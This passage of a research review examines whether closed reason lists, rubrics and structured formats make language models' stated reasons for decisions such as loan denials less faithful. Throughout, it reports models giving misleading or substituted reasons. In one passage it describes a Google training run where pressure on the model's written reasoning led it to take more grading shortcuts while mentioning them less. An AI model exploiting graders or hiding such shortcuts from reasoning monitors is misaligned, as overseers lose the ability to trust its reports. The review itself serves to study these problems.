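| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 20 |
| Be fair and follow the act | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 35 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 15 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 29 |

The last column counts the combinations of model, state and group in which "other" was significantly more common for the minority areas. The paper concludes that instructions against bias make this disparity worse. The count rose with the general appeal to fairness and with the examiner role, but it fell to 15 when the instruction specifically told the models to ignore the neighbourhood. The counts are a rough measure, because a gap is more likely to be significant when there are more denials to compare.

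Qwen's response to the general appeal is the most troubling. In Illinois, it now gave fewer codes for Black areas than for White areas, an average of 4.39 against 5.21. The codes for Black areas were also less informative. "Other" appeared in 68.1% of denials for Black areas and 41.7% of those for White areas, while nearly every specific reason became less common for the minority areas. Counting codes alone could therefore give the false impression that the instruction had overcorrected.

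Llama-3.1's reasons changed in another way. Without any added instruction, it cited collateral more often for the minority areas in 13 of the 15 combinations, and there was no significant difference in how often it cited credit history. When the researchers told it to ignore the neighbourhood, the difference for collateral disappeared and a difference for credit history appeared in 10 combinations. For Asian areas in Illinois, for instance, it cited credit history in 56.8% of denials, compared with 44.3% for the matching White areas, although the prompt still contained no credit data. The mock prosecutors similarly found fault with whichever quality the Black juror had, but the experiment doesn't show that the causes are alike.

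These results on instructions are the least reliable part of the audit. Developers train each model on its own layout for marking where the instructions end and the user's message begins. The researchers used one layout for all four models, and at least three of them had learned a different one. Every model still answered in the required format, so they evidently understood the task. But the wrong layout can affect how much weight a model gives to the system message, where the researchers put the added instructions.

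### Do the models give the same reasons as lenders?

Because the applications were real, Agarwal and colleagues could compare each model's codes with those of the lender that had denied the loan. They used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of codes on both lists by the number of codes on either:

$$J = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Here $M$ is the model's set of codes and $L$ is the lender's. A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no codes. With no added instruction, average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 across the models, states and groups.

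Much of this apparent disagreement could arise because the models cited the lender's reason along with others. Suppose a lender cites only collateral and a model cites collateral, credit history and insufficient cash. The model has found the lender's reason but scores only 0.33. A model that cites five codes can't score above 0.2 against a lender that cites one. In the data that Horowitz and colleagues studied, lenders gave an average of about 1.2 codes per denial, while the models' averages ranged from 2.2 to 6.

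Citing too many reasons is itself a problem, because an applicant who receives five or six codes can't tell which one mattered. If the approved list contains the real reason, a model that cites most of the list will seldom omit it, but the cited reasons are unlikely to all be principal reasons.

The models made their own decisions, and their reasons should match those decisions even where a lender would have reasoned differently. Agreement with lenders therefore doesn't test faithfulness, but it is more useful for tracing the extra codes. For three of the models, agreement scores were slightly lower for the minority areas, by 0.008 to 0.023 on average. The lender had denied this same applicant in this same neighbourhood, so the codes that a model added for the minority version were mostly not ones the lender had used.

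### The missing comparison

The four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. A lender might well use a larger model or have a person review the codes before sending them out, and either could change the results.

The models never explained the same denials in free prose, which is the bigger gap in the evidence about formats. They might have found convenient reasons there too, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the janitor's loan.

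If the finance model had been free to write a sentence explaining the denials that cited credit history, it might have written that the application contained no credit information. In that case, the list turned a true statement into a misleading one. But the model might instead have made up a record of late payments, in which case the code only shortened a false statement.

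## Does the format itself make stated reasons less faithful?

A required format probably makes stated reasons less faithful in some cases, but most of the evidence is indirect. To show that the format is the cause, researchers have to give the same model the same task, change only the form of the answer, and check the stated reasons against what drove the decision. Several studies from 2026 hold the task fixed and vary the form, but few of them check the reasons, and those that do test restrictions milder than a closed list.

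### Asking, restricting and training

Developers can impose a format in three ways, which affect the model differently.

The simplest way to require a format is to ask for it in the prompt. The model then gets the list of options before it starts writing, so it can pick "other" when nothing else fits, but it can also fail to follow the format.

Developers can instead restrict the output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability and picking one. Software can block every token that would break the format and divide the probability among the rest. If each reason is a single token and $L$ is the list of permitted reasons, the probability of reason $r$ becomes

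$$P_L(r) = \frac{P(r)}{\sum_{r' \in L} P(r')}$$

Suppose a model would give "neighbourhood" as its reason 60% of the time, "debt" 25%, "credit" 10% and "other" 1%, with the remaining 4% spread over other words. (These figures are invented.) If the model must choose from a list containing only "debt", "credit" and "other", their probabilities rise to 69%, 28% and 3%. The decision hasn't changed, but the most likely reason is now "debt", which the model would otherwise have given only a quarter of the time. "Other" is the only truthful entry on the list, but it comes up just 3% of the time because the model was already unlikely to write that word.

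Training changes the model itself. If a company trained a model on thousands of approved notices, the model would tend to write in that style even when nobody asked it to. This is the hardest of the three to spot because it wouldn't appear in the prompt or the output settings.

### Naming the evidence first

Kalyvas and colleagues tested whether models can edit a text to reverse their own verdict, and they varied the prompt. Ten models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, decided whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another. Each model then judged its edited text, and the researchers counted the edit as a faithful explanation if the verdict reversed.

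They asked for the edit in three ways. For the plain request, they started a new conversation, told the model which verdict the text had received and asked for a minimal edit. In another version, they made the same request in the conversation where the model had given its verdict. In the evidence-first version, they told the model to list only the words that had caused the verdict, then change only a minimal set of those words.

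In the paper's example, a review calls a film dull and predictable and says it failed to engage the audience. Under the plain request, the model's edit calls the film "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Under the evidence-first request, the model lists "dull, predictable, failed, engage", and its edit changes "failed to" to "managed to" but keeps the phrase about engaging the audience.

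These are the averages over the 20 combinations of model and task:

| Request | Verdict reversed | Edits that fell on evidence people had marked | Closeness to the original (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Same conversation | 65% | 43% | 0.76 |
| Evidence first | 63% | 46% | 0.80 |

The evidence-first explanations look best on the last two measures, which are the ones a human reader would notice. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for evidence first lowered faithfulness, and it did reverse fewer verdicts than the same-conversation version in 13 of the 20 combinations. But the evidence-first prompts also left out the earlier conversation, as the plain request did, so the plain request is the fairer comparison. Evidence-first did better than the plain request in 11 combinations and worse in 9.

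Six of those nine came from the three largest Qwen models, which did worse on both tasks. On average, their reversal rate fell from 90% to 84%. The largest Llama model's rate rose from 82% to 89% on film reviews and hardly changed on the other task. These results better support the more limited claim in the paper's abstract, that guidance "does not consistently improve faithfulness".

The list may have caused the drops in faithfulness where they occurred. If it leaves out something that mattered, such as the tone of a whole sentence, the edit can't change it. A model asked for the decisive words in a film review will probably list the strong adjectives, which human annotators would also mark. The explanation then looks sensible even if those adjectives didn't determine the model's verdict.

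Another, less interesting possibility is that small edits reverse fewer verdicts even when they change the right words. The test can't separate the two possibilities. A model that rewrote every bad review as a rave would reverse nearly every verdict, but a reader would learn very little from its edits about which words had mattered.

The choice of prompt mattered much less than model size. Averaged over the three requests, the smallest Llama model reversed its verdict on film reviews 4% of the time, and the largest did so 89% of the time.

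### Asking for more reasons

The clearest evidence that a prompt affects stated reasons comes from Arunkumar V, who compared a short default explanation with a request for every reason. The test included 210 denials that had more than one reason, and a record of how the policy had been applied showed what those reasons were.

With the default request, Gemma-3-12B disclosed a true reason in 88% of these cases, but acting on its explanation would have led to approval in only 23%. When the prompt asked for every reason, acting on the explanation would have led to approval in 84% of cases for Gemma-3-12B, but only 55% for Llama-3.1-8B.

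This is good evidence that a short format can cause omissions, since the same models could supply many of the missing reasons when asked. But the second prompt also told the models to be complete, and a short answer can easily hold two reasons, so the comparison doesn't test length alone. The models in Arunkumar V's study were also explaining how a written policy applied to a case, which is easier than reporting what influenced their own judgment.

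### Structured output or ordinary prose

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) found almost no effect of format. It tested whether emotional pleas sway language models that are supposed to apply fixed rules. Eight models decided nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency care. Each case came with either a plea or a neutral passage of about the same length. In one of the loan cases, the applicant's credit score was 672 and the minimum was 680, so the right answer was to deny the loan whatever the applicant wrote.

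The models normally answered in JSON, a structured format that software can read, with fields for the decision, the facts used, the facts ignored and the codes of the rules that applied. Chun and Elkins ran 5,760 trials, half in JSON and half in ordinary prose, to see whether this structure was protecting the models from the pleas. The pleas lowered the rate of favourable decisions by 0.5 percentage points in JSON and 0.8 points in prose. In a separate comparison, cutting the JSON from four fields to two also made little difference.

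That is some reassurance that a form won't distort decisions, but the figures measure only the effect of the pleas. If JSON had made every model ten points stricter with and without a plea, the effect of the plea would still have been close to zero. The margins of error were also roughly 4 points either way, which is larger than most of the hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

The cases also left little room for judgment. Chun and Elkins separately tested a case in which the model had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress" on an assignment. The plea raised approvals by 8.2 points in that case, but the uncertainty range included no effect. They didn't compare JSON with prose there, although the format would have had more chance to affect the decision.

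They also did not compare the reasons given in the two formats, though this would have been easy to test. They had most of what they needed, since the rule codes were a closed list and the prose answers included an explanation. The right code is obvious when an applicant fails a single numerical threshold.

The form's field for ignored facts did produce useful disclosures. In the main experiment, 54% of answers to emotional pleas listed emotional content there, compared with 5% of answers to neutral passages. The pleas had almost no effect on decisions overall, so most of these entries were probably true.

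### Reading a prediction before or after the reasons

*Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* compares direct yes-or-no answers, a highly restricted format, with answers that follow a written rationale. Its models predicted how shoppers would behave, such as whether someone would redeem a coupon. The rationale was two to four sentences in the customer's voice. Both formats used the same model and the same facts about the customer.

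The researchers measured how well each version ranked the customers who acted above those who didn't, and the version with the rationale did worse in 12 of 13 comparisons. They calculated that a split that uneven would happen by chance about 3 times in 1,000. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they reuse the same few models and groups of customers, so the result is somewhat less striking than it sounds.

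The table gives the lead of the direct answer in hundredths of a point on that scale.

| What the model had trained on | Grocery coupons, Southeast Asia | Online vouchers | Grocery coupons, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific to shoppers | −2.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Answers to many retail questions | 1.5 | 8.4 | – |
| Answers from invented customers | 9.5 | 14.5 | – |
| Answers for this same task | – | – | 3.0 |
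| Retail answers, many with a rationale first | 13.7 | 12.5 | 9.3 |

In the remaining two comparisons, GPT-5.5 did 1.4 points better when it gave a number before its prose, and one model that wrote a rationale first made the same prediction for all 380 customers.

The sentences inside the reasoning block caused the harm, not the layout. When the researchers inserted an empty block before the answer, the ranking barely changed (0.745 against 0.748).

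Only 17% of the rationales mentioned the strongest predictor of whether someone will use a coupon, which is how often they have used coupons before. In the model trained on rationales, the correlation between this record and the prediction fell from 0.72 to 0.31 when a rationale came before the prediction.

The other clue is that the model's rationales were repetitive. In the US data, 33% of them began with one of three stock openings, and many of these rationales were about price, whoever the customer was. The model trained on the same task mentioned past behaviour more often and kept nearly all of its correlation with that behaviour. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* treats both clues as accompanying the gap and possibly not causing it. The order clearly matters, because putting the answer before the rationale in a matched test raised the score from 0.649 to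 0.736.

Writing a rationale first made one model slightly worse at ranking customers but far more accurate about how many would redeem a coupon. Among the Southeast Asian customers, 20% redeemed one. The model's direct answers implied an average chance of 76%, while its answers after a rationale implied 21%.

The test compares the model's prediction with what the customer did, while faithfulness is about whether the stated reason matches what drove the prediction. If a model writes about price, ignores the customer's record and then predicts on the basis of price, its prediction may be poor but its reason is faithful. The drop in correlation suggests that something like this happened, with the rationales rarely mentioning the record and the predictions that followed depending on it less.

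Stated reasons would be less faithful if a company mixed the two versions, for example by taking the prediction from the direct answer, because that ranks customers better, and printing the rationale beside it. The prediction would then follow the customer's record closely, but about five in six rationales would leave the record out. The study didn't test what models write when they explain an answer they have already given, so the problem might be smaller if the rationale came after the answer.

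In Rastogi's experiment, a model's stated reason looks faithful when the model answers freely but not when it must answer with a single letter. The model chose between six films and said it had ruled one out because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death to that profile, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. But when it had to answer with a single letter, the added sentence raised the film's probability only from 5.5% to 7.9%, while an irrelevant sentence raised it to 8.9%.

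Across the study, the two kinds of answer agreed on whether the content of an added sentence mattered, but disagreed in four of six tests of whether its position mattered. Rastogi tested three explanations for the disagreement and found no support for any of them. The single-letter answers were also sensitive to where the instruction appeared. In one model, moving it from a separate message into an existing one changed the probability about tenfold in more than a third of cases.

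The models had to give all these reasons in one form, naming a rejected candidate and what its profile lacked. In one set of tests, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so at least some of the reasons affected the choice. Two other sets showed no clear difference. Rastogi didn't run the same test on reasons that models offered without being asked, a comparison that would have shown whether the required form made the reasons less faithful.

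### When training rewards certain reasons

*Scored vs. Generated Readouts* trained a model to write reasons using examples, many of them written by another language model that had been told what the customer did. When the customer hadn't acted, about half of the drafts gave a false disqualifying circumstance. The researchers removed these by requiring every fact in a draft to appear in the customer's data. Without that check, the training would have taught the model to make up facts to support a known answer. The check can't catch a true fact that had nothing to do with the outcome.

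Training can also discourage a model from stating particular reasons. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at how often the model took shortcuts (earning a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task) and how often it mentioned them.

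Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which Google treats as evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

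The 61% is not the share of disclosures that disappeared. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention then rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The model still disclosed most of its shortcuts, but used fewer of the telltale words. The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released.

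Like a closed list, this pressure makes a true reason harder to give without removing its influence on the decision. But a list limits only what the model can write in a given answer, and it may include an "other" option. Training pressure is applied repeatedly and changes the model's habits. In Google's run, it also applied to the reasoning the model wrote while working on the task, whereas a lender's list usually applies to a notice that comes after the decision.

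A closer parallel would be a lender that trained its model on feedback from staff who marked down any draft notice that gave an awkward reason. The staff might only want notices that are easy to defend, but the model could learn to leave out awkward reasons without changing how it makes decisions, even if the official list of reasons allowed them.

Cheng reports that Google's Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Even without training to do so, a model with that kind of control might be able to follow an instruction to keep a subject out of its reasoning and still be influenced by it.

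### Closed lists against free text

A search found no study that gave a model the same cases with a closed list and with free text and then checked which reasons were more faithful, though one may exist. The mortgage audit used a closed list without a free-text version, and Chun and Elkins used both kinds of answer without scoring the reasons. The closest to a direct test is the evidence-first request, in which a model writes its own list of words and then has to keep to it. Its results were mixed.

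The case against closed lists is therefore mainly theoretical. If the list omits the real reason and the model has to pick an entry, it will give a false reason unless it picks "other". Nobody has measured how often this happens compared with free text, where models also leave out real influences and cite convenient facts instead. A list that contains the real reason could even help, because the entry might prompt the model to mention a factor it would otherwise leave out.

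The evidence against short answers is better, because Arunkumar V compared two requests on the same denials and knew the true reasons.

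## When a model fills in a rubric or checklist, does its decision follow from it?

A code from a closed list is usually recorded after the decision, but a model can complete a rubric or checklist first. That order seems safer because the model can use what it has already written, so the completed form can influence the verdict, unlike reasons written afterwards. A teacher or doctor can also read the form, correct an entry and expect the result to change.

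A model filling in a rubric still has the essay or loan file in its input and may base its decision directly on that document, perhaps before it writes the first entry. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from models' internal activity whether the models would call an external tool, in some cases before they had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity, between 7% and 79% of the decisions flipped, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

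Putting the reasons first may change less than one would expect. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026), three models checked facts and wrote a justification either before or after the verdict. Each model's accuracy differed by less than three points between the two orders. One of them, LLaDA, is a diffusion model, which can fill in the words of its answer in any order. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, LLaDA settled the verdict within the first few steps and wrote the justification with the verdict already in place.

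### Why a matching form proves little

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained very small models on arithmetic problems with one written intermediate step. For 5 × 4 − 3, a model might write "20 − 3" and then "17". The output looks the same whether the model worked out 17 from the written step or from the original problem. Changing the 20 to 30 and letting the model finish distinguishes the two cases. An answer of 27 means it used the written step, and 17 means it skipped it.

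In an arithmetic experiment, tiny models learned to use intermediate steps when nearly all the steps in their training data were correct. Once the share of wrong steps passed a threshold, the models learned to skip them and calculate from the original sum. A large model that has read many carelessly completed rubrics might learn something similar, though an experiment with tiny models can't show that.

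### Editing the form

Somov and colleagues applied the same idea to rubrics and checklists. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the completed form into the answer:

- **Grading:** the model ticks items on a chemistry rubric, and the grade is the number of ticks.
- **Fact-checking:** the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and the answers determine the verdict.
- **Tables:** the model writes a query that tests a statement against a table, and running the query gives true or false.
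- **Code:** the model records a short program's variables line by line, and the record determines the program's output.

They tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Their consistency score before editing is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches its own form:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of cases where } C(f) = a}{\text{number of all cases}}$$

Here $f$ is the form the model filled in, $a$ is its answer, and $C$ is the fixed rule, so $C(f)$ is the answer that the form implies. The researchers then replace the form with an edited version, $f'$, leave everything else in place, and ask for the answer again, $a'$. The stricter score requires a match both times:

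$$\text{strict score} = \frac{\text{number of cases where } C(f) = a \text{ and also } C(f') = a'}{\text{number of all cases}}$$

In one grading case, a student had to explain why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen-3 8B ticked seven of the eight rubric items and gave a grade of 7, so the form and the grade matched. The researchers then unticked the item about how potential energy relates to ionization energy, so the form implied a 6. The model still had the student's full answer, which deserved the 7, but it gave a 6. This case counts towards both scores. If the model had given a 7 again, the case would have counted only towards the first.

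The model failed differently on a second student's answer, ticking four items but giving a grade of 6. When the researchers supplied the correct rubric, which had two ticks, the model gave a grade of 2. The new grade matched the edited form, but the case still fails the strict score because the original grade didn't match the original form.

Somov and colleagues put the average gap between the two scores at about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Averaging over all 12 models gives almost the same range:

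| Task | Matched its own form | Matched the edited form | Matched both | Gap (own minus both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| Code | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |
| Tables | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |

The gap overstates how often models ignore an edit, because the strict score requires two successes. A model that always used the form but miscounted at random one time in ten would score 90% when one success was required and 81% when two were. In grading, the models matched the edited form nearly as often as their own, so most of the gap there seems to come from unreliable counting. The drops of about 15 points in fact-checking and code are harder to explain this way. However, the fact-checking prompt told models to base the verdict on the checklist without saying how to combine the answers, so an edited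 answer could reasonably support more than one verdict.

Models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced errors into a correct form than one that corrected an incorrect form. This is a problem for supervising a model by correcting its checklist. This difference may be partly because the corrections were all on cases the model had already got wrong, which were probably harder.

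### Bad arithmetic or a way around the form?

If a model can't reliably count eight ticks, its answer will differ from its form even when it tries to use the form. Somov and colleagues therefore had eight of the models pass the completed form to a small program, which computed the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. The main exceptions were two small models on the grading task, with gaps of 26 and 18 points. These models apparently had trouble copying the rubric into the program's input.

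The researchers conclude that the gap comes largely from failed computation. That may be right for grading, but the tool result can't establish it. The program takes over the arithmetic and also stops the model from giving its own answer, so the gap would close whether the cause was failed arithmetic or the model giving its own answer.

The code results are better evidence that some models really do go around the form. One example in the paper is a program that adds 1 to a number and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the record shows y = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers change the record to y = 7, so a model that uses it should answer 14. A model that works directly from the program will answer 8 again. The sum is trivial, and larger models should find it easier. Yet in the Qwen family, the larger models followed edited code records less often:

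| Qwen-3 model | Grading: matched edited form | Code: matched its own record | Code: matched edited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| 14 billion | 77% | 54% | 27% |
| 32 billion | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| 235 billion | 83% | 74% | 17% |

The largest model follows edited rubrics well but edited code records badly. A more likely explanation than poor arithmetic is that it can work through the program itself and doesn't need the record.

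Ignoring the edited record may not be a fault, since the record is plainly wrong and a careful person might ignore it too. Nor does it prove that the model ignored its own, correct entries the first time. The test shows whether someone can steer the decision by editing the form, which is slightly different from whether the form produced the original decision.

A model may change its decision when its form is edited even if it didn't rely on the form it wrote itself. Cox and colleagues replaced small models' reasoning with an ellipsis, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. But when they substituted reasoning with a mistake in it, every model changed more than half of its answers about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism. The models mostly hadn't needed the reasoning to reach their answers, but they followed it when someone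 else supplied it.

### Stronger instructions and training

Somov and colleagues tested prompts that told the model to follow the form. The most forceful version called the form "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", to be followed even against common sense. Averaged over the 12 models, the strict score rose only from 46% to 48% in grading and from 46% to 51% in fact-checking. The change varied widely by model. In fact-checking, Qwen-3 32B rose from 50% to 76%, while the 235-billion-parameter model fell from 10% to 1%.

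Training had a larger effect. The researchers trained two models to prefer answers that followed an edited form over answers that kept the original verdict. In grading, Qwen-3 8B's strict score rose from 52% to 73%, but Llama-3.1 8B's rose only 2 points. In code, the two models gained 7 and 12 points.

In fact-checking, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 63% to 92%, and the share of its verdicts that matched its own checklists rose from 72% to 93%. But its strict score fell from 31% to 29%. Judged only by accuracy and agreement with the checklists, the training would have looked very successful.

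### Letting a program make the decision

Having a program compute the answer is an older idea. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic problem into symbols and a solver works out the answer, so the reasoning is faithful as long as the translation is correct. *PolicyGuard* (2026) does something similar for companies that check documents against their own policies. A language model answers narrow factual questions about the document and cites evidence, and then a program, rather than the model, reaches the overall verdict by applying the policy's rules to those answers.

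Having a program compute the decision from the completed form guarantees that the decision follows from the form, but not that it is right. In Somov and colleagues' tests, average accuracy with the program fell from 59% to 50% in fact-checking, from 49% to 28% on tables and from 40% to 30% in code, while accuracy in grading barely changed. Some of the loss probably came from badly formed inputs to the program, and some probably came from faulty forms, which a model could previously ignore and still get the right answer. In fact-checking, models did best with no checklist, at 82%.

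Adding up the scores with a program also doesn't show where they came from. They may reflect the halo effect familiar to teachers, in which a good overall impression of an essay raises the marks for grammar, structure and everything else. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this effect in language models that graded Brazilian school essays on five skills. It measured how strongly the five scores moved together after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality. Among six cheaper models, the median of this measure fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when each skill was scored in a separate request, so scoring all five at once had apparently let one impression affect multiple scores. The study found no credible evidence that the models showed a stronger halo effect than trained human graders.

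Comparing a model's score for each skill with human graders' marks wouldn't reveal the problem either. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found that when models gave only an overall score for a language learner's writing, that score sometimes tracked human marks for a particular skill better than the models' scores for that skill did.

The same thing could happen with a loan rubric. If an applicant's neighbourhood gave the model a poor overall impression, the model might take a point off several entries. The program would add up the scores correctly and deny the loan, and nothing on the form would show the neighbourhood's influence.

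### When the rubric leaves the winner open

The tests so far used forms that imply exactly one answer. Many rubrics don't. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two replies to someone who asks how to get to campus. Reply A suggests walking or the bus and mentions the cost. Reply B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each reply meets two of them:

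| Criterion | Met by | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and under the second, B wins by the same margin. The rubric allows both, so it doesn't determine a winner. In general, let $x_k$ be +1 if only A meets criterion $k$, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are equal. A's lead is

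$$\sum_k w_k x_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if this sum is positive under every weighting the rubric allows. A judge that picks a winner without that support, and without declaring the extra weighting it needs, commits what Pan and colleagues call silent value completion.

Checking the form can't catch this kind of omission. Every entry may be accurate and compatible with the verdict, but the form doesn't show the weighting that decided the outcome. A rubric with fixed points and a pass mark, like the loan rubric in the opening section, avoids this particular problem.

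Pan and colleagues gave six open models exact criterion results, so the models didn't have to score anything. They told the models to pick a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, to declare conflicts undecided, and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes. All six models handled every clear win and every tie correctly. But in 1,345 conflicts, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

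Some of these choices depended on which reply came first. When the researchers swapped the order, a model chose the same reply both times in 577 cases. In all of them, it chose the reply that met more criteria. These choices matched the majority rule that the instructions had banned, but the match can't show how the models made them.

With reasoning turned on, the tested models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 conflict judgments, so this failure mostly disappears when the rule is explicit and the model can reason. But reasoning can't supply a weighting that the rubric's author never chose. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a leading commercial model, the actual replies and a rubric that left the trade-offs open, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts and stated no premise for the choice in 119 of those. Given the explicit rule for the same replies, it picked no winners. The output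 format changed along with the instructions, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

A complete decision rule still leaves the scoring to the judge. Pan and colleagues took pairs of answers on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol declared a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. Each verdict followed from the model's scores, but those scores differed from the raters'.

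People disagree in the same way. When the researchers applied the rule to a rater's own scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they applied the same rule to the average scores of the three other raters, the result contradicted it in 28.8%, a difference that came entirely from who had filled in the form.

### Right decisions with missing grounds

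Contracts, benefit rules and company policies usually determine the outcome, so a justification can be checked against the grounds they require. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for six models and four kinds of decision, such as whether a policy applies or whether a basketball trade is allowed. In its opening example, two responses correctly reject a claim, so a check of the decision alone would pass both. But one cites a missed deadline that a valid waiver had excused, while the other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because it wasn't covered.

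On average, 40.2% of correct decisions had incomplete or inconsistent grounds, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst. The standard is strict. Even when failing one condition is enough to deny an applicant, a response that stops there can count as incomplete because it skipped the other conditions. Software assigned the labels, but human experts agreed with them 87% of the time.

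These figures measure whether the stated grounds meet the rules' requirements, not whether those grounds led to the decision, so the response that cites the missed deadline may still be faithful.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a form with prose on the same cases, which few studies do. They prompted models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence, either in structured fields or in ordinary prose. The share of correct decisions with incomplete grounds was about 40% with a prompt that didn't demand full coverage, 39% with the fields and 38% with prose. Neither reduction was statistically significant. For completeness, at least, the fields seem to have made almost no difference.

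Having a second model check the first one's justifications wouldn't help much. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 existing evaluators on cases where the decision was correct, and the best scored 57% at telling complete justifications from incomplete ones, where guessing would score 50%. A model they trained for the task scored 69%. Llama-3.1-70B accepted nearly all the complete justifications but caught only about one in ten of the incomplete ones.

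## How can one test whether a format widens the gap?

Nobody seems to have compared a closed list with free text on the same decisions, but the experiment isn't hard to run. A researcher finds a factor that changes a model's decisions, has the model explain those decisions in several formats, and counts how often the explanations in each format omit the factor or replace it with a false reason.

### Finding a factor that matters

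Suppose a hypothetical lender uses a model to decide on 1,000 loan applications. A researcher writes two versions of each application that differ only in whether the applicant wants to repay over 24 or 48 months. The model makes the same decision on both versions in 880 pairs. It approves only the 24-month loan in 100 pairs and only the 48-month loan in 20.

Many models vary a little from one run to the next, so some of these 120 flips could be chance. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain why so many more went one way than the other. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gives the formula, in which $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of flips in each direction:

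$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_1-n_2)^2}{n_1+n_2} = \frac{(100-20)^2}{120} = 53.3$$

If the length of the loan made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 53.3. A researcher who tests many factors needs a stricter cutoff, like the one Arcuschin and colleagues used, because otherwise about one in 20 irrelevant factors would pass by chance.

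As in the religion test, the surplus in one direction, here 80, is a rough estimate of how many flips the factor caused. But the factor could also have caused the 20 flips in the other direction, since a longer loan has smaller monthly payments, which might count in its favor when the applicant is on a tight budget. Running each version several times would help separate flips caused by the factor from chance ones.

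If the application states the monthly payment, the researcher has to change it along with the length, and then can't tell which change the model reacted to. Leaving the payment unchanged would make the application contradict itself, and the model might react to the contradiction.

Language models that write the edits can also produce odd cases. Arcuschin's team had a model check the edits, and that removed 42% of the candidate factors. Even so, the applicant in the religion example from the opening section had a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation, an unusual but possible combination.

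Changing one factor at a time also misses causes when a denial has two sufficient grounds. If only the assets of the housing applicants described earlier were changed, they would still be denied because of their home, so the test would not count their assets as a cause.

### Explaining the same decisions in different formats

Each flipped pair contains one approval and one denial, so the researcher has 120 denials to explain. They give the model each application with its decision and ask for the main reason. The model answers once in free text, once from a list of codes that includes "length of loan", and once from the same list with that code removed. Each request starts a new conversation so one answer can't influence the next.

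The decisions stay fixed, so the format can affect only the explanations. If $N$ is the number of denials in which the factor made the difference, the two error rates are

$$\text{omission rate} = \frac{\text{denials whose stated reason leaves out the factor}}{N}$$

$$\text{substitution rate} = \frac{\text{denials whose stated reason is a factor that had no effect}}{N}$$

Substitution is harder to establish than omission, because a denial can have more than one cause. The model might also have approved a 48-month loan if the applicant had had more savings. In that case, "insufficient cash" leaves out the length of the loan but isn't false. The researcher can test this by raising the savings in the application and running the model again. Suppose they have run this kind of test for every reason listed in the table as unrelated.

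| Format | Names the loan's length | Gives another answer | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| List with the right code | 72 | 48 | 40% |
| List without the right code | 0 | 30 "other", 90 an unrelated reason | 100% |

Free text leaves out the cause half the time, so a list with a 50% omission rate would be no worse than free text. A list that includes the right code does better, perhaps because seeing "length of loan" prompts the model to cite it.

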